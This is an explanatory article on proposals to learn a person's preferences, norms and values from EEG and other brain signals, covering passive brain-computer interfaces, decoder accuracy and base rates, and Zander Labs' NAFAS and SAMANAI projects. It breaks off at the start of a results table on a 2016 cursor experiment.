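# Learning human preferences, norms and values from brain activity

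## What does it mean to learn a person's values from brain activity?

Learning values from brain activity is a proposed way of teaching a machine what a person likes, expects and thinks right or wrong. Sensors record the brain's spontaneous reactions to everyday events, and software estimates from those reactions how the person judges the events. For example, suppose a household robot interrupts a dinner guest's story to announce that the laundry is dry. The host disapproves, but she says nothing and her face doesn't show it. However, she is wearing a light headset with electrodes, and within a second the software matches her brain's response to her earlier reactions to mistakes. It stores the match with a description of the scene, including that a guest was speaking when the robot spoke and that the matter wasn't urgent. After enough similar records, the robot learns to wait for a pause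 before making such announcements.

*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) described a system that detects an unspoken "that's not what I meant" in a user's brainwaves, so that an AI could try to correct itself. Detecting that an AI has misunderstood an instruction is much less than learning what its user values.

### What the host's reaction might show

Her reaction could be evidence of several things that ordinary speech runs together.

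An *interpretation* is what she thinks is happening. She thinks the robot has cut her friend off. If she had thought the story was over, the same words at the same moment would have seemed well timed. She evaluates the scene as she understands it, so a machine that gets her understanding wrong will misclassify her reaction.

A *preference* ranks options. For example, she would rather the robot waited than spoke. Preferences can be about minor things, and people don't have to justify them. She may also prefer the robot to have a lower voice, and its voice may be all that bothered her.

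A *norm* is a group's shared expectation about conduct. In her circle, people don't talk over a guest. She can know this norm and react when the robot breaks it without caring much about it herself, because she expects her friend to mind. In a family where everybody talks at once, the robot's interruption would not have broken a norm.

If she has a *moral attitude* to the interruption, she thinks it is wrong whatever the custom. For example, if she finds it disrespectful to treat a friend's words as less important than laundry, she will find it disrespectful in the noisy family too.

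A *value* is a lasting concern, such as hospitality or respect, that underlies many judgements of this kind. Values can also conflict. If the robot interrupts to say that the kitchen is on fire, she will be grateful, even though she respects her guest as much as before.

The entry in the robot's files fits all of these readings, but they call for different behaviour. If she minded the volume, the robot should speak softly but may keep interrupting. If she was upholding a norm about guests, it may interrupt when the family is alone. If she cares about respect, the robot can also learn something about situations that involve no talking. She may also have only been startled. Psychologists separate *valence*, how good or bad something seems to a person, from *salience*, how strongly it draws attention, and a loud voice from behind is highly salient whether or not anyone objects to it.

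### Explicit and implicit feedback

The host could have told the robot to wait next time or pressed a thumbs-down button. Either would have been *explicit feedback*, which is a rating, choice, correction or instruction that a person gives on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is information about a person's evaluation that comes from reactions they did not intend as a message, such as a frown or a brain response.

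Researchers define "implicit" slightly differently. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* defines it by the absence of purposeful intent from the user. *The Reality and Limitations of Implicit Control based on Passive Brain-Computer Interfacing*, the final report of a German Research Foundation (DFG) project, uses a stricter definition, which requires that the human be unaware that the interaction is taking place. The looser definition fits the dinner table example better, because the host put the headset on herself and knows what it does, but was not intentionally communicating with it.

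Explicit feedback already plays a large part in making AI models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), engineers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers. People then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The engineers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. This training assumes that a person picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Finally, the language model produces new answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards higher reward)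 then shifts the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Collecting the comparisons takes money and time. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. Raters also have biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, which the finished model can pick up. The format discards information too. In early work at Anthropic, raters marked how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which answer they preferred.

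By 2026, people rating answers is only part of how developers train their models. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from other AI models, and that developers have been moving computing effort towards *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the tests on a piece of code. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one before combining the results into a single reward. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. The Foresight Institute's podcast summary *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals* contrasts continuous neural feedback with "current methods based on human ratings", which leaves out a good part of current methods. The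 contrast still has some force, because no program can check whether the robot was rude to the guest, and an AI judge with a rubric can apply only the criteria that somebody has thought to give it.

### Three ways to record the reaction

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It picks up changes in the brain's electrical field within milliseconds, but it locates their source poorly because the skull and scalp smear the signal. Jacobs, in *Typing with your brain*, calls signals recorded from outside the head weak and diffuse compared with those from implanted electrodes. EEG is easy to wear. Military Times' *AI-powered military neurotech* (2026) describes $500 headphones with fabric EEG sensors, on sale since June 2025, whose software estimates how well the wearer is concentrating and suggests a break when attention flags. The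 headphones show that EEG can be wearable, but not that it can detect disapproval, which is far harder to estimate than concentration.

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin, the pigment that carries oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood slowly, so the change peaks around five seconds after the event that triggered the activity. The light reaches only the outer layers of the brain. People can wear the equipment as a cap or headband.

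*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) uses a powerful magnet to measure the same slow changes in blood oxygen. It covers the whole brain, including deep structures, at a resolution of a few millimetres, but the person has to lie still inside a scanner.

fMRI therefore can't be used at the dinner party, though laboratory studies with it can still show which regions take part in which judgements. The fNIRS signal would peak only after the robot had finished its sentence, the guest had laughed and the host had begun to think of an apology, so her responses to these events would overlap. This is the main reason most work on reactions to single events uses EEG. Alimardani and Hiraki (2020) also cite EEG's relatively low price in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*.

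### From a recording to an estimate

An *event-related response* is the brain activity that follows a particular event at a fairly regular delay. In EEG it amounts to a few millionths of a volt, and the brain's other activity is usually several times larger. To isolate the response, researchers traditionally present the same kind of event a hundred times, line up the recordings at the moment of the event and average them. This reduces activity unrelated to the event to about a tenth of its original size, while the response remains.

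One such response is the *error-related potential*, which follows an event that a person perceives as an error. Alimardani and Hiraki report that it appears when people notice their own mistakes, when feedback informs them of one, and when they see someone else make one, as the host does. She also doesn't have to decide to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) gives this as the reason for using it to train robots, since the person can supply the evaluation without stopping work.

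The robot, however, interrupted only once, so it cannot average a hundred reactions to get a clean signal. It needs *single-trial decoding*, which classifies the reaction to one event using a *decoder*, a trained classifier that turns a stretch of recording into an estimate such as "error noticed" or "no error noticed". Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), in *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*, built a decoder for people watching a cursor move. They recorded from 64 electrodes and divided the period from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each movement into eight windows. They then used linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to weight each electrode in each window so that responses to good and bad movements were as far apart as possible. For a new movement, the decoder applied those weights and returned a number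 between −1 and +1. The average responses differed most clearly at about 180 milliseconds, well before anyone could have put an objection into words.

A decoder of this kind yields only a label, not a sentence such as "how rude". According to the Foresight Institute summary, what the sensors can pick up is very different from a person's thoughts or inner monologue. The decoder needs labelled examples from the person concerned, since patterns vary between individuals and even between one session and the next. The cursor experimenters could label theirs easily because they knew where the target was and hence which movements were bad. Disapproval of a robot's manners has no such target, so somebody would at some point have to ask the host what she thought. The decoder also needs the time of the event, which Alimardani and Hiraki point out is often missing outside the laboratory. The interruption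 could be timed from the robot's first syllable or from the moment when the host realised that her friend had not finished.

*Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* gives 65 to 95 per cent as the typical range of single-trial accuracy. Such figures mean little without the *chance level*, the accuracy that guessing would achieve. With two equally common classes, it is 50 per cent. But if only one event in five is an error, a decoder that ignores the brain data and always answers "no error" is right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers can guard against this by averaging the accuracies for the two classes, which gives that decoder a score of 50 per cent. Small samples can also mislead. Over 40 trials split equally between two classes, random guessing is at least 60 per cent accurate about one time in eight.

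Even when a decoder performs well above chance, most of the reactions it flags can be mistakes if the reaction is rare. Suppose the host disapproves of 50 out of 1,000 events in a day, and the decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, both for those events and for all others. It will correctly flag 40 of the 50, but it will also flag 190 of the 950 events she did not mind, so fewer than one in five flags will mark real disapproval.

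### Passive brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into input for a machine. These interfaces are usually classified into three types. With an *active* interface, the user deliberately produces brain activity to give a command. For example, the host might imagine moving her left hand, having trained the robot to interpret this as "stop". With a *reactive* interface, she steers the machine by attending to something it presents. If "wait" and "go on" flash in turn on a panel and she concentrates on "wait", the machine can identify her choice from her brain's stronger response to that word. A *passive* interface interprets brain activity that she produces without trying to control anything, such as her response to an interruption she dislikes.

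The user's purpose, which the original definition uses, is a better test of whether an interface is passive than the absence of a stimulus. Alimardani and Hiraki describe passive interfaces more narrowly, as working from spontaneous activity without any need for the user to receive stimuli, such as a system that monitors a driver for drowsiness. Taken literally, this would exclude the host, whose reaction has an obvious external trigger. But their own review counts the detection of perceived errors as a passive use.

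That definition comes from Thorsten Zander and Christian Kothe, who presented the idea with colleagues at a conference in Graz in 2008. Until then, work on brain-computer interfaces had mostly served people with severe paralysis, who needed a way to send commands. In *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2011), Zander and Kothe widened the focus to human-machine interaction in general and to brain activity that users do not produce for the purpose of control. They proposed that this activity could inform a machine about its user's intentions, emotional states and interpretations of a situation. At a meeting in 2014, researchers in the field chose the name *neuroadaptive technology* for technology that changes its behaviour according to what a passive interface detects.

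Early systems mostly translated a momentary state into a fixed response, such as sounding an alarm when a driver was drowsy. Zander and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the machine should instead record a person's responses, along with the event and context that evoked each one, and use them to build a *user model*, a set of estimates that links kinds of situation to that person's likely reactions. The first demonstration was their cursor, which moved towards a target that participants had in mind, without the participants knowing that they were guiding it. Krol, Andreessen and Zander, in *Passive brain–computer interfaces*, later ordered the field's systems by how interactive they are, from those that only assess a mental state to those that adapt automatically, and noted that the more interactive systems are also more autonomous.

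On a website announcing a conference for July 2017, Zander and Krol imagined transferring "at least parts of our intelligence and our thinking" to a machine. In December 2023 Zander's company, Zander Labs, signed a contract worth about €30 million with Cyberagentur, a German agency for cybersecurity research, for a project named NAFAS. The agency's *Revolution in neuro-adaptive human-machine interaction* (2023) quotes Zander as saying that the work will make it possible to transfer the user's "knowledge, values and aims" to the machine. In fifteen years the goal had grown from detecting a state such as drowsiness, which a researcher can check against the driver's eyelids, to learning a person's values, for which no comparable check exists.

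Advocates want to learn values from brain activity because people can express only a small part of what they perceive and judge, and expressing it takes effort. Zander and colleagues call this a communication bottleneck. A computer can present its user with practically unlimited information, while the user has to break every intention down into small explicit commands. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026), who has his own neurotechnology company, applies the same idea to RLHF and argues that ratings capture only part of how people value things. The dinner party partly supports them, since the host had a clear opinion but would have damaged what she wanted to protect by voicing it. Zander hopes for more. Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how* quotes him calling his team's work "the only promising technology that could really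 solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that people would endorse. This is a company founder's opinion of his own product, and the bottleneck does not establish it. Speech and ratings may well leave out most of what the host noticed that evening, but that doesn't show that the electrodes on her scalp pick up any of the rest.

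## How could a system build a model of a person's judgements in daily life?

If the robot's file on the host read only "disliked something, 8.14 pm", the robot would have nothing to go on the next evening. It has to tie each reaction to the situation that produced it, and then apply what it has learned to situations it has not met before. At the dinner party the procedure would go like this:

1. *Record the situation.* The robot logs that it is announcing the laundry, that a guest is speaking and that the matter isn't urgent.
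2. *Detect a reaction.* The decoder estimates from the host's EEG whether she disapproves of something.
3. *Attribute the reaction.* The robot decides which event she disapproves of, since her friend has also just spilled some wine.
4. *Store the pair.* It files the event and its circumstances together with the estimate.
5. *Generalise.* It works out which other situations resemble this one in the respects that matter to her.
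6. *Predict.* Before its next announcement, it estimates how likely she is to object.
7. *Correct.* It compares the prediction with her reaction and adjusts the model.

The cursor experiment of 2016 ran this whole loop on a very small scale. The software caused every event itself, so it knew exactly when each one happened. Nothing else was going on, and the software only had to learn where the person wanted the cursor to go. For everyday judgements, engineers have built parts of the loop, but the complete loop is still a proposal. Zander Labs' *Neuro-enabling technology for next generation solutions* describes detecting mental states as something the company already does, and describes an AI learning from those states as part of a "future platform".

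### Recording the situation

*Context-Aware Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Zander and Jatzev, 2012) considers interfaces that account for the technical system and the environment as well as the user's mental state. The robot can easily record its own part in the scene by logging what it said and when. Cameras and microphones have to capture the rest, and a program must turn their output into a description.

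Vision-language models, which can describe images in words, make this much easier than it was in 2012. In an abstract in *The Fifth Neuroadaptive Technology Conference* (Society for Neuroadaptive Technology, 2026), Praneel Bhatia of the startup Auryal described a system in which one model controls a simulated robot and another narrates what the robot appears to be doing. A third component monitors a human observer's brain signals for signs of error, agreement, surprise or workload, and uses them to trigger spoken-style corrections while the robot keeps working. Bhatia tested the system with synthetic brain signals, so the test showed that the software can connect a reaction to a description of the scene in real time, but not that real reactions would be clear enough to steer the robot.

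The description also limits what the robot can learn. Suppose the guest was telling a story about her late father, but the log contains only "guest speaking". The robot can then learn that the host dislikes interruptions of guests, and it will avoid interrupting a guest who is reading out football scores just as strictly.

### Detecting a reaction when nobody knows where to look

In the cursor experiment the decoder analysed a fixed period after each movement, but in everyday conversation nobody marks the moments to analyse. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, tested existing decoders in conversation. Two men first watched a cursor jump around a four-by-four grid of points 534 times and silently judged whether each jump was acceptable, while 64 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers used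 the clearest jumps to train a decoder for each man. The decoders distinguished jumps towards the target from jumps away from it with 67 per cent accuracy for one man and 64 per cent for the other. Guessing would rarely have exceeded 56 per cent.

The men then did a spoken task with an AI voice assistant, which presented 60 sentences. Some ended as expected, such as with onions going into the soup, and others ended oddly, such as with someone tasting mould in it. Software transcribed the conversation and timed every word, while the decoder produced a value 50 times a second. The values fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the key words. They also fluctuated between jumps when the researchers ran the decoder continuously over the grid recordings that had trained it. The researchers therefore did not calculate an accuracy for the conversation.

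Two participants are too few for a firm conclusion. But five of the six authors work for Auryal, which develops AI that adapts to brain signals, so they had reason to hope for a better result. They suggest that the change of task partly explains it. A jump goes either towards a target or away from it, whereas a word can fit its sentence in some respects and not in others. Another limitation is that the participants rated how *expected* each word was, so even a clear brain response would have shown surprise, which people can also feel at things they like.

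The same team did better with mental workload. They trained a decoder on two other men, who alternated between doing subtractions and relaxing, and then applied it while the men spelled increasingly difficult words for a voice assistant. Over ten rounds, the estimated workload rose significantly for one man. For the other, it rose until about the seventh round and then fell, with no significant overall trend. The researchers could average the decoder's output over each round, without knowing exactly when any event happened, because workload lasts longer than a reaction such as disapproval of an interruption, which may be over in a second.

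A decoder that runs continuously also has a problem with numbers. Suppose that 2 per cent of moments contain a relevant reaction. The decoder has a *sensitivity* of 80 per cent, which means that it detects 80 per cent of those reactions, and a *specificity* of 80 per cent, which means that it correctly leaves 80 per cent of the other moments unflagged. Now take 10,000 one-second moments, or a little under three hours of dinner party:

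- 200 moments contain a relevant reaction, and the decoder flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 moments contain none, and the decoder flags 1,960 of them anyway.

Only 160 of the decoder's 2,120 detections are right, or about 7.5 per cent. This share is lower than in the earlier example, where the robot had a list of 1,000 events to check, because most moments contain no event that anyone would react to. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since a decoder that caught every reaction would still be right in only about 9 per cent of its detections. For half of the detections to be right, specificity would have to rise to more than 98 per cent.

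The task is easier if the robot examines only the seconds after its own announcements. If the host reacts to one announcement in five, half of the reactions that the same 80 per cent decoder detects will be real. But the robot would then learn only how she judges the robot. It would miss her reaction to a guest's cruel joke, which might reveal more about her values than her opinions about laundry.

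### Which event caused the reaction?

Even when a system detects a reaction correctly, it still has to work out the cause. Within about two seconds, the robot spoke, the guest broke off, wine spread across the tablecloth and the host remembered that she had left the oven on. The brain's responses to events this close together overlap. Her thought about the oven is the hardest cause to identify, because no camera or microphone can record it.

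Eye tracking can narrow down the possible causes of a response. If the host's eyes land on the tablecloth and a response follows at the usual delay, the wine is the likely cause. The moment the eyes come to rest also gives the decoder the starting time it lacked in the conversation experiment. At the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology conference, Michael Wimmer reported a study of augmented reality, where a display adds digital information to objects in view. When people looked at information that did not match the object, their EEG showed an *N400*, a response to things that don't fit their context. Wimmer concludes that detecting such mismatches is feasible in principle.

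Yanzhao Pan, in the same programme, described a virtual reality game in which players select an object by looking at it and a passive interface estimates whether they want to interact with it. Nineteen people played. In the calibration data, the decoder was 85 per cent accurate at detecting an intention to interact and 66 per cent accurate at distinguishing between two possible actions. During live play, its average accuracy was about 70 per cent. So gaze and EEG can be combined while somebody is using a system. But intending to pick up an object is very different from making a judgement about it, and the software knew the position of every object in the virtual world.

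Gaze is also of little use for identifying which sound a person is reacting to. The host could be looking at her friend with sympathy while noise from the robot behind her annoys her.

Repeated observation can separate possible causes of disapproval that gaze cannot. Suppose the robot makes 40 announcements over a few months. Half of them interrupt a guest and half do not, and each half contains ten loud announcements and ten soft ones. The decoder flags disapproval after seven of the ten loud interruptions and seven of the ten soft ones. When no guest is interrupted, it flags disapproval after only three of the ten loud announcements and three of the ten soft ones. We would expect these results from a decoder with 70 per cent accuracy if the host always minds the interruption and never minds the volume.

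But if the robot had spoken loudly whenever it interrupted and softly at all other times, the two explanations would fit equally well, and more announcements of the same kind would not help. The robot would have to vary its volume on purpose and observe the host's reaction. Researchers call this *cognitive probing*. The problem is that the robot would be provoking the host in order to study her.

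### Storing the reactions and adding them up

Software for the storage step already exists. *NeuroSkill™* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2026) describes an open-source system that time-stamps each stretch of recording from wearable devices, including consumer headsets. A model trained on large amounts of such data then converts each stretch into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that similar recordings get similar lists. The system keeps the raw data, the embeddings and any labels the user adds, such as "working" or "finished a call". A search for "work" finds the moments with related labels, and then other moments when the user's brain activity looked similar. An AI agent can consult this record before it answers.

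One of their hypothetical examples is close to the loop described above. A traveller is stuck at an airport and about to miss a family celebration, and an AI's advice to calm down only makes him angrier. By recording its suggestions alongside his reactions, the AI could learn to stop giving that advice when he is already very upset. Kosmyna and Hauptmann show that a program can keep and search such a record, but they report no test of the system's accuracy and no study with users. They also don't establish whether two moments with similar embeddings involve similar judgements. By default, the system compares periods of 24 hours or less, because longer searches fully occupy the computer's graphics processor.

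Keeping a record is useful mainly because many weak readings can together provide strong evidence. Suppose the robot has interrupted a guest on five evenings, and the decoder labelled the host's reaction as disapproval four times and as approval once. The decoder is right 70 per cent of the time, whether she approves or disapproves. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her disapproving and approving of such interruptions, so the starting odds are 1 to 1.

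A label of disapproval has a probability of 0.7 if she minds and 0.3 if she doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds that she minds by 7/3. The single label of approval divides them by 7/3. The result is:

(7/3)⁴ × (3/7) = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 are a probability of about 93 per cent. If the decoder were right only 60 per cent of the time, each label would change the odds by a factor of 6/4, giving odds of (6/4)³ ≈ 3.4 to 1, or a probability of about 77 per cent. A decoder that is nearly useless for one evening can therefore be quite informative over a month, which is the strongest technical point in the proposal's favour. The two men in the grid experiment had decoders with accuracies between 60 and 70 per cent.

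The calculation assumes that the host feels the same way about all five interruptions and that the decoder's errors are independent. But errors can have a shared cause. Suppose the robot interrupts five times in one evening, and the headset has slipped so that the decoder repeats any mistake it makes the first time. Five labels of disapproval would then give no more evidence than one, and the correct probability would be 70 per cent. A robot that treated the labels as independent would calculate odds of (7/3)⁵ to 1, a probability of almost 99 per cent.

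The problem is worse if the decoder consistently responds to the wrong thing. For example, it might actually detect when the host is startled. Because the robot has a loud voice, the decoder would then report disapproval after 80 per cent of its interruptions, even if she was pleased to hear about the laundry. After 20 interruptions the robot would have about 16 labels of disapproval and four of approval, and would calculate odds of (7/3)¹², or roughly 26,000 to 1, that she minds. Further evenings would make the robot more certain of this wrong conclusion.

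The robot can't discover this from the labels, because a decoder that correctly detects an annoyed host could produce the same 16 and four. The test the decoder passed during calibration doesn't help either. The odds above depend on the decoder's accuracy for table manners, which may be anything even if it is 70 per cent accurate for cursor jumps. Someone has to find out what the host really thinks of a sample of interruptions, and the obvious way is to ask her.

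### Generalising, predicting and correcting

The robot will never meet the same dinner party twice, so it needs a rule that covers new scenes. One simple rule gives each feature of a scene a weight and passes the total through the same function σ that turns score differences into probabilities in RLHF:

P(she objects) = σ(b + w₁ × guest speaking + w₂ × urgent)

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose the robot has learned b = −1, w₁ = 2.2 and w₂ = −3. For an announcement about laundry while a guest is speaking, the total is 1.2 and the probability that she objects is about 77 per cent. If the announcement is instead about a fire in the kitchen, the total is −1.8 and the probability is 14 per cent.

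But the robot can learn w₂ only from urgent announcements. If all its stored examples concern laundry and parcels, w₂ would stay at zero. The robot would then put the risk of an objection at 77 per cent for the fire as well, and wait until the story was over to report it. A real system would probably start with a language model, which already contains the general knowledge that people want to be told about fires. Brain data would then only have to adjust that knowledge to one person, which is a much smaller and more plausible task than teaching a machine values.

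Acting on a prediction can prevent the robot from finding out that the prediction was wrong. Once the robot is 93 per cent sure that the host dislikes interruptions, it stops interrupting her, so it receives no more reactions to interruptions. If she was secretly glad of the laundry announcements, she will no longer get them and may never find out why.

Explicit feedback can resolve this uncertainty. Suppose the robot asks the next morning whether it should have spoken, and her answer reflects her real opinion 95 per cent of the time. Her answer multiplies the odds in favour of the opinion she gives by 19. Matching that effect takes between three and four independent labels from the 70 per cent decoder, all in agreement, or about seven from the 60 per cent decoder. People don't want to answer questions about every event in their day, so the implicit record may still be useful for choosing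 which questions to ask. The labels that NeuroSkill's users type in serve a similar purpose to her answer, since they link recordings to something the person has said.

### What happens outside the laboratory

All these calculations take the decoder's accuracy as given. In daily life, the decoder would have to work while the person moves. Muscles and eyes also generate electrical signals, and people at a dinner party chew, talk and look around. In the conversation experiment, each scene had a cross in the middle to keep the participants' eyes steady, and after recording, Mihić Zidar and colleagues used the complete data to remove signals that did not come from the brain. A robot that reacts during the dinner has to remove such signals as the data arrive.

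Several speakers at the 2026 conference were working on these problems. Their abstracts give results with little detail about method, so the figures are provisional.

| Obstacle | Work in the conference programme |
|---|---|
| Muscle and eye signals | Nils Harmening models them as separate sources, and tested the method in a simulation with 15 subjects. |
| A headset that shifts | Daniele Germano's software detects that a recording has changed and corrects for it. Workload detection afterwards did not differ significantly from the original session. |
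| Signals that drift over time | Bogdan Kozyrskiy reports that fixed decoders degrade rapidly, and outlines a benchmark for how many new labelled examples they need to recover. |
| Differences between people | Ricardo Licona Muñoz trained a workload decoder on other people's data and reached 74 to 78 per cent on people it had not met. |

The last result is the most relevant to decoders that need no calibration. The researchers trained on everybody except one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each participant. An average of up to 78 per cent is good for a decoder trained without any of the wearer's data. But the decoder only had to distinguish high from low workload, and the programme gives no comparable figure for disapproval. Large pretrained EEG models, the kind NeuroSkill uses, might compensate for differences between people's brain activity. Urban Sirca, who is testing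 these models with noise and missing electrodes, says their robustness is poorly understood. Slides published by Games for Health Europe (2026) for a talk that covered NAFAS list reliable decoding across users, without personalisation, first among the "main challenges to solve".

At home, collecting Kozyrskiy's labelled examples would mean asking the host again, perhaps every few days, what she thought of something, and the system was supposed to save her that effort.

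The hardware has improved more visibly. Selina Wriessnegger compared a single electrode channel in the ear with 32 on the scalp while 20 people did a memory task. The ear and scalp signals agreed best in the alpha band, a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second, with a correlation of about 0.54. Wriessnegger calls this a "coarse approximation" of scalp activity in the abstract. An earpiece may be good enough to track a slowly changing state such as drowsiness, but this result does not show that it can pick up the brief response to a single event.

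Zander Labs' *NAFAS’ Unobtrusive Mobile EEG electrodes* (2025) reports a test of printed patches that stick to hairless skin on the forehead, under the eye and around the ear. Nineteen people wore the patches, and 20 others wore a laboratory set-up with 96 electrodes. Both groups did tasks that normally produce seven well-known brain responses. After averaging the recordings over many trials and people, the researchers could recover known responses from the patches. The wearers said they hardly noticed the patches.

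This result is useful on comfort and signal quality, but the company's own description shows its limits. The patches still needed gel, and a laboratory amplifier recorded the signal. For one of the two comparisons, the researchers selected the patch electrode whose average looked most like the laboratory electrode's, which makes a match more likely. The robot also needs to decode one reaction from one person, and a clear average over 19 people is necessary but not sufficient for that.

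### NAFAS and SAMANAI

These patches come from NAFAS (Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems), the largest attempt so far to take the technology out of the laboratory. According to Cyberagentur's *30 million euros* (2023), Zander Labs won the December 2023 contract against four other bidders. Cyberagentur is owned by the German federal government and led jointly by the ministries of defence and the interior. Its *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)* (2023) gives the budget as €29.85 million over 48 months. The partners include two Fraunhofer institutes, the Dutch research organisation TNO, the EEG manufacturer Brain Products and three universities. At the end, the project is to deliver four demonstrators for internal and external security.

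The wider aim is still to transfer a user's values to the machine. On its project page, Zander Labs sets out a plan with three technical parts:

- wearable EEG hardware that people can put on themselves;
- "universal classifiers", which are decoders that work on anyone without calibration and run on a dedicated chip;
- a platform that links the decoded states to their context in order to infer the user's intentions, goals and preferences.

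The third part is the learning loop. The classifiers depend on a large collection of recordings. Fraunhofer IDMT's *NAFAS* also lists this collection among the project's planned outputs, with 4,000 EEG datasets. The title of a 2025 blog post in Zander Labs' *Publications* mentions 1,000.

By April 2026 the first phase was over. Laurens Krol, the company's research director, told the Berlin conference that this phase had concentrated on foundations: data collection, decoders that work without calibration, and mobile hardware. Fraunhofer IDMT's *Mobile EEG for neuroadaptive systems* (2026) reports that the institute has finished its work on the patches and that the whole project is expected to end in November 2027.

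Zander Labs' *Critical milestone with fully integrated brain-computer interface system* (January 2026) announces the company's main result, a working system that combines the electrodes, a small 24-channel amplifier and a chip that decodes locally, so that raw brain data need not leave the device. The system estimated the user's cognitive load and adjusted a screen interface in real time. The company says that its algorithms "decode any individual's brain activity without prior personalization". It calls the data highly accurate but gives no accuracy figure, number of users or comparison with a calibrated decoder, so nobody can judge from the announcement how well the system works. The release quotes the project's manager at Cyberagentur in support, but Cyberagentur is paying for the work and Fraunhofer helped to build the electrodes, so neither can serve as an independent check.

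The demonstration covered only cognitive load, whatever its accuracy. It showed two of the seven steps listed at the start of this section, detection and an immediate response. It stored no record of the user's judgements, let alone their values.

Zander Labs sells its technology under the name SAMANAI. On its product page, *SAMANAI®*, the company promises to turn EEG into "training-ready signals" that customers can use as rewards for their AI models, and offers universal classifiers that work "across people and environments". The page describes this in the present tense, although the January demonstration was about adapting an interface and the company's other page places AI learning in the future. The section on the science behind the product cites two works, a 2025 overview of passive interfaces and a 2026 paper for an IEEE conference, *Towards Neuroadaptive Technology: Ongoing Reflections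 on Project NAFAS*. That paper is also the only research item in the company's list of publications, and the rest are mainly blog posts and press material.

SAMANAI is also the name of a patented method. Zander Labs' *AI solutions imbued with human-like logic* lists one European patent under that name as granted and another as pending. The company describes the granted patent as a way to interpret and classify continuous brain activity and supply it to a machine learning system, which adapts to the context. The pending one adds the user's behaviour and data from the task. Together they describe much of the learning loop, but a patent's owner does not have to show how accurately the method reads anybody's judgements.

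The company has had more trouble in the United States with a similar application, filed in September 2022. Prosecution Insights' *Method, Device, and System for Processing Context Related Operational and Human Mental* (2026) reproduces a decision in which the patent examiner rejected all 20 claims. The claims include a method for putting human "subjective interpretations" into a learning algorithm, and a version of it that uses brain activity to calculate the reward in reinforcement learning. The company's list gives no application numbers, so it is not certain that this is the American counterpart of SAMANAI.

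The examiner objected that the claims amount to an abstract idea carried out with generic components, because they specify no particular technique for recording or decoding the signal. The examiner also found the claims obvious from earlier patent documents, one of which described using a person's implicit reactions to improve an AI agent that drives a simulated car. The decision is not final, and the company can still amend its claims or argue against it. A second American application, covered in Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Systems for Improving Artificial Intelligence from Context Data* (2026), was also still under examination in April 2026.

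## Can a machine learn from brain responses to its own actions?

Several laboratories have tried to use brain activity as a reward in reinforcement learning, a method that Zander Labs claims in its American patent application. They made the problem easier by letting the machine learn only from reactions to its own actions. They also chose tasks with a right answer, so they could check what the machine had learned.

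The experiments differ in where the feedback came from. In a *closed loop*, a person watches the machine, their decoded reaction changes what the machine does next, and they react to that. In an *offline* study, researchers train the machine on old recordings of brain activity or with a program that imitates a decoder. An offline study can show that feedback of a certain quality would be good enough to learn from, but not that a person watching this particular machine would provide it.

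### Steering a cursor without knowing it

Nineteen people took part in the 2016 cursor experiment by Zander and colleagues. Each watched a four-by-four grid of points with a red target in one corner and a cursor that started near the opposite corner. Every few seconds the cursor jumped to a neighbouring point, in one of up to eight directions. Participants pressed one of two keys to indicate whether they judged each jump acceptable for reaching the target. The computer logged the keypresses but never used them to move the cursor.

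For the first 600 jumps the cursor moved at random, while the researchers collected examples for each person's decoder. They counted jumps straight towards the target as good and jumps at least 135 degrees off course as bad, and left out the jumps in between. Three people did only this part. For the other 16, the decoder then classified the person's reaction to each later jump as good or bad. A reaction classified as good made the cursor more likely to choose that direction again, and one classified as bad made it less likely.

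A simplified version of this update shows how the cursor could cope with a decoder that makes mistakes. Suppose each of the eight directions starts with a weight of 1, giving each a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. When the decoder reports a good reaction to a jump, the weight of that direction doubles, and when it reports a bad one, the weight halves. If the target is in the south-west corner and the decoder correctly reports a good reaction to a south-west jump, the probability of another such jump rises to 2/9, or 22 per cent. After a second correct report it is 4/11, or 36 per cent. If the decoder then wrongly reports a bad reaction to the next south-west jump, the probability falls back to 22 per cent, still well above the initial 12.5 per cent. The user model in the experiment consisted of eight probabilities like these.

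The researchers counted how many jumps the cursor needed to reach the target. For comparison, they also simulated a cursor that always received correct feedback. These are the medians:

| Grid | Random movement | Brain feedback | Correct feedback (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
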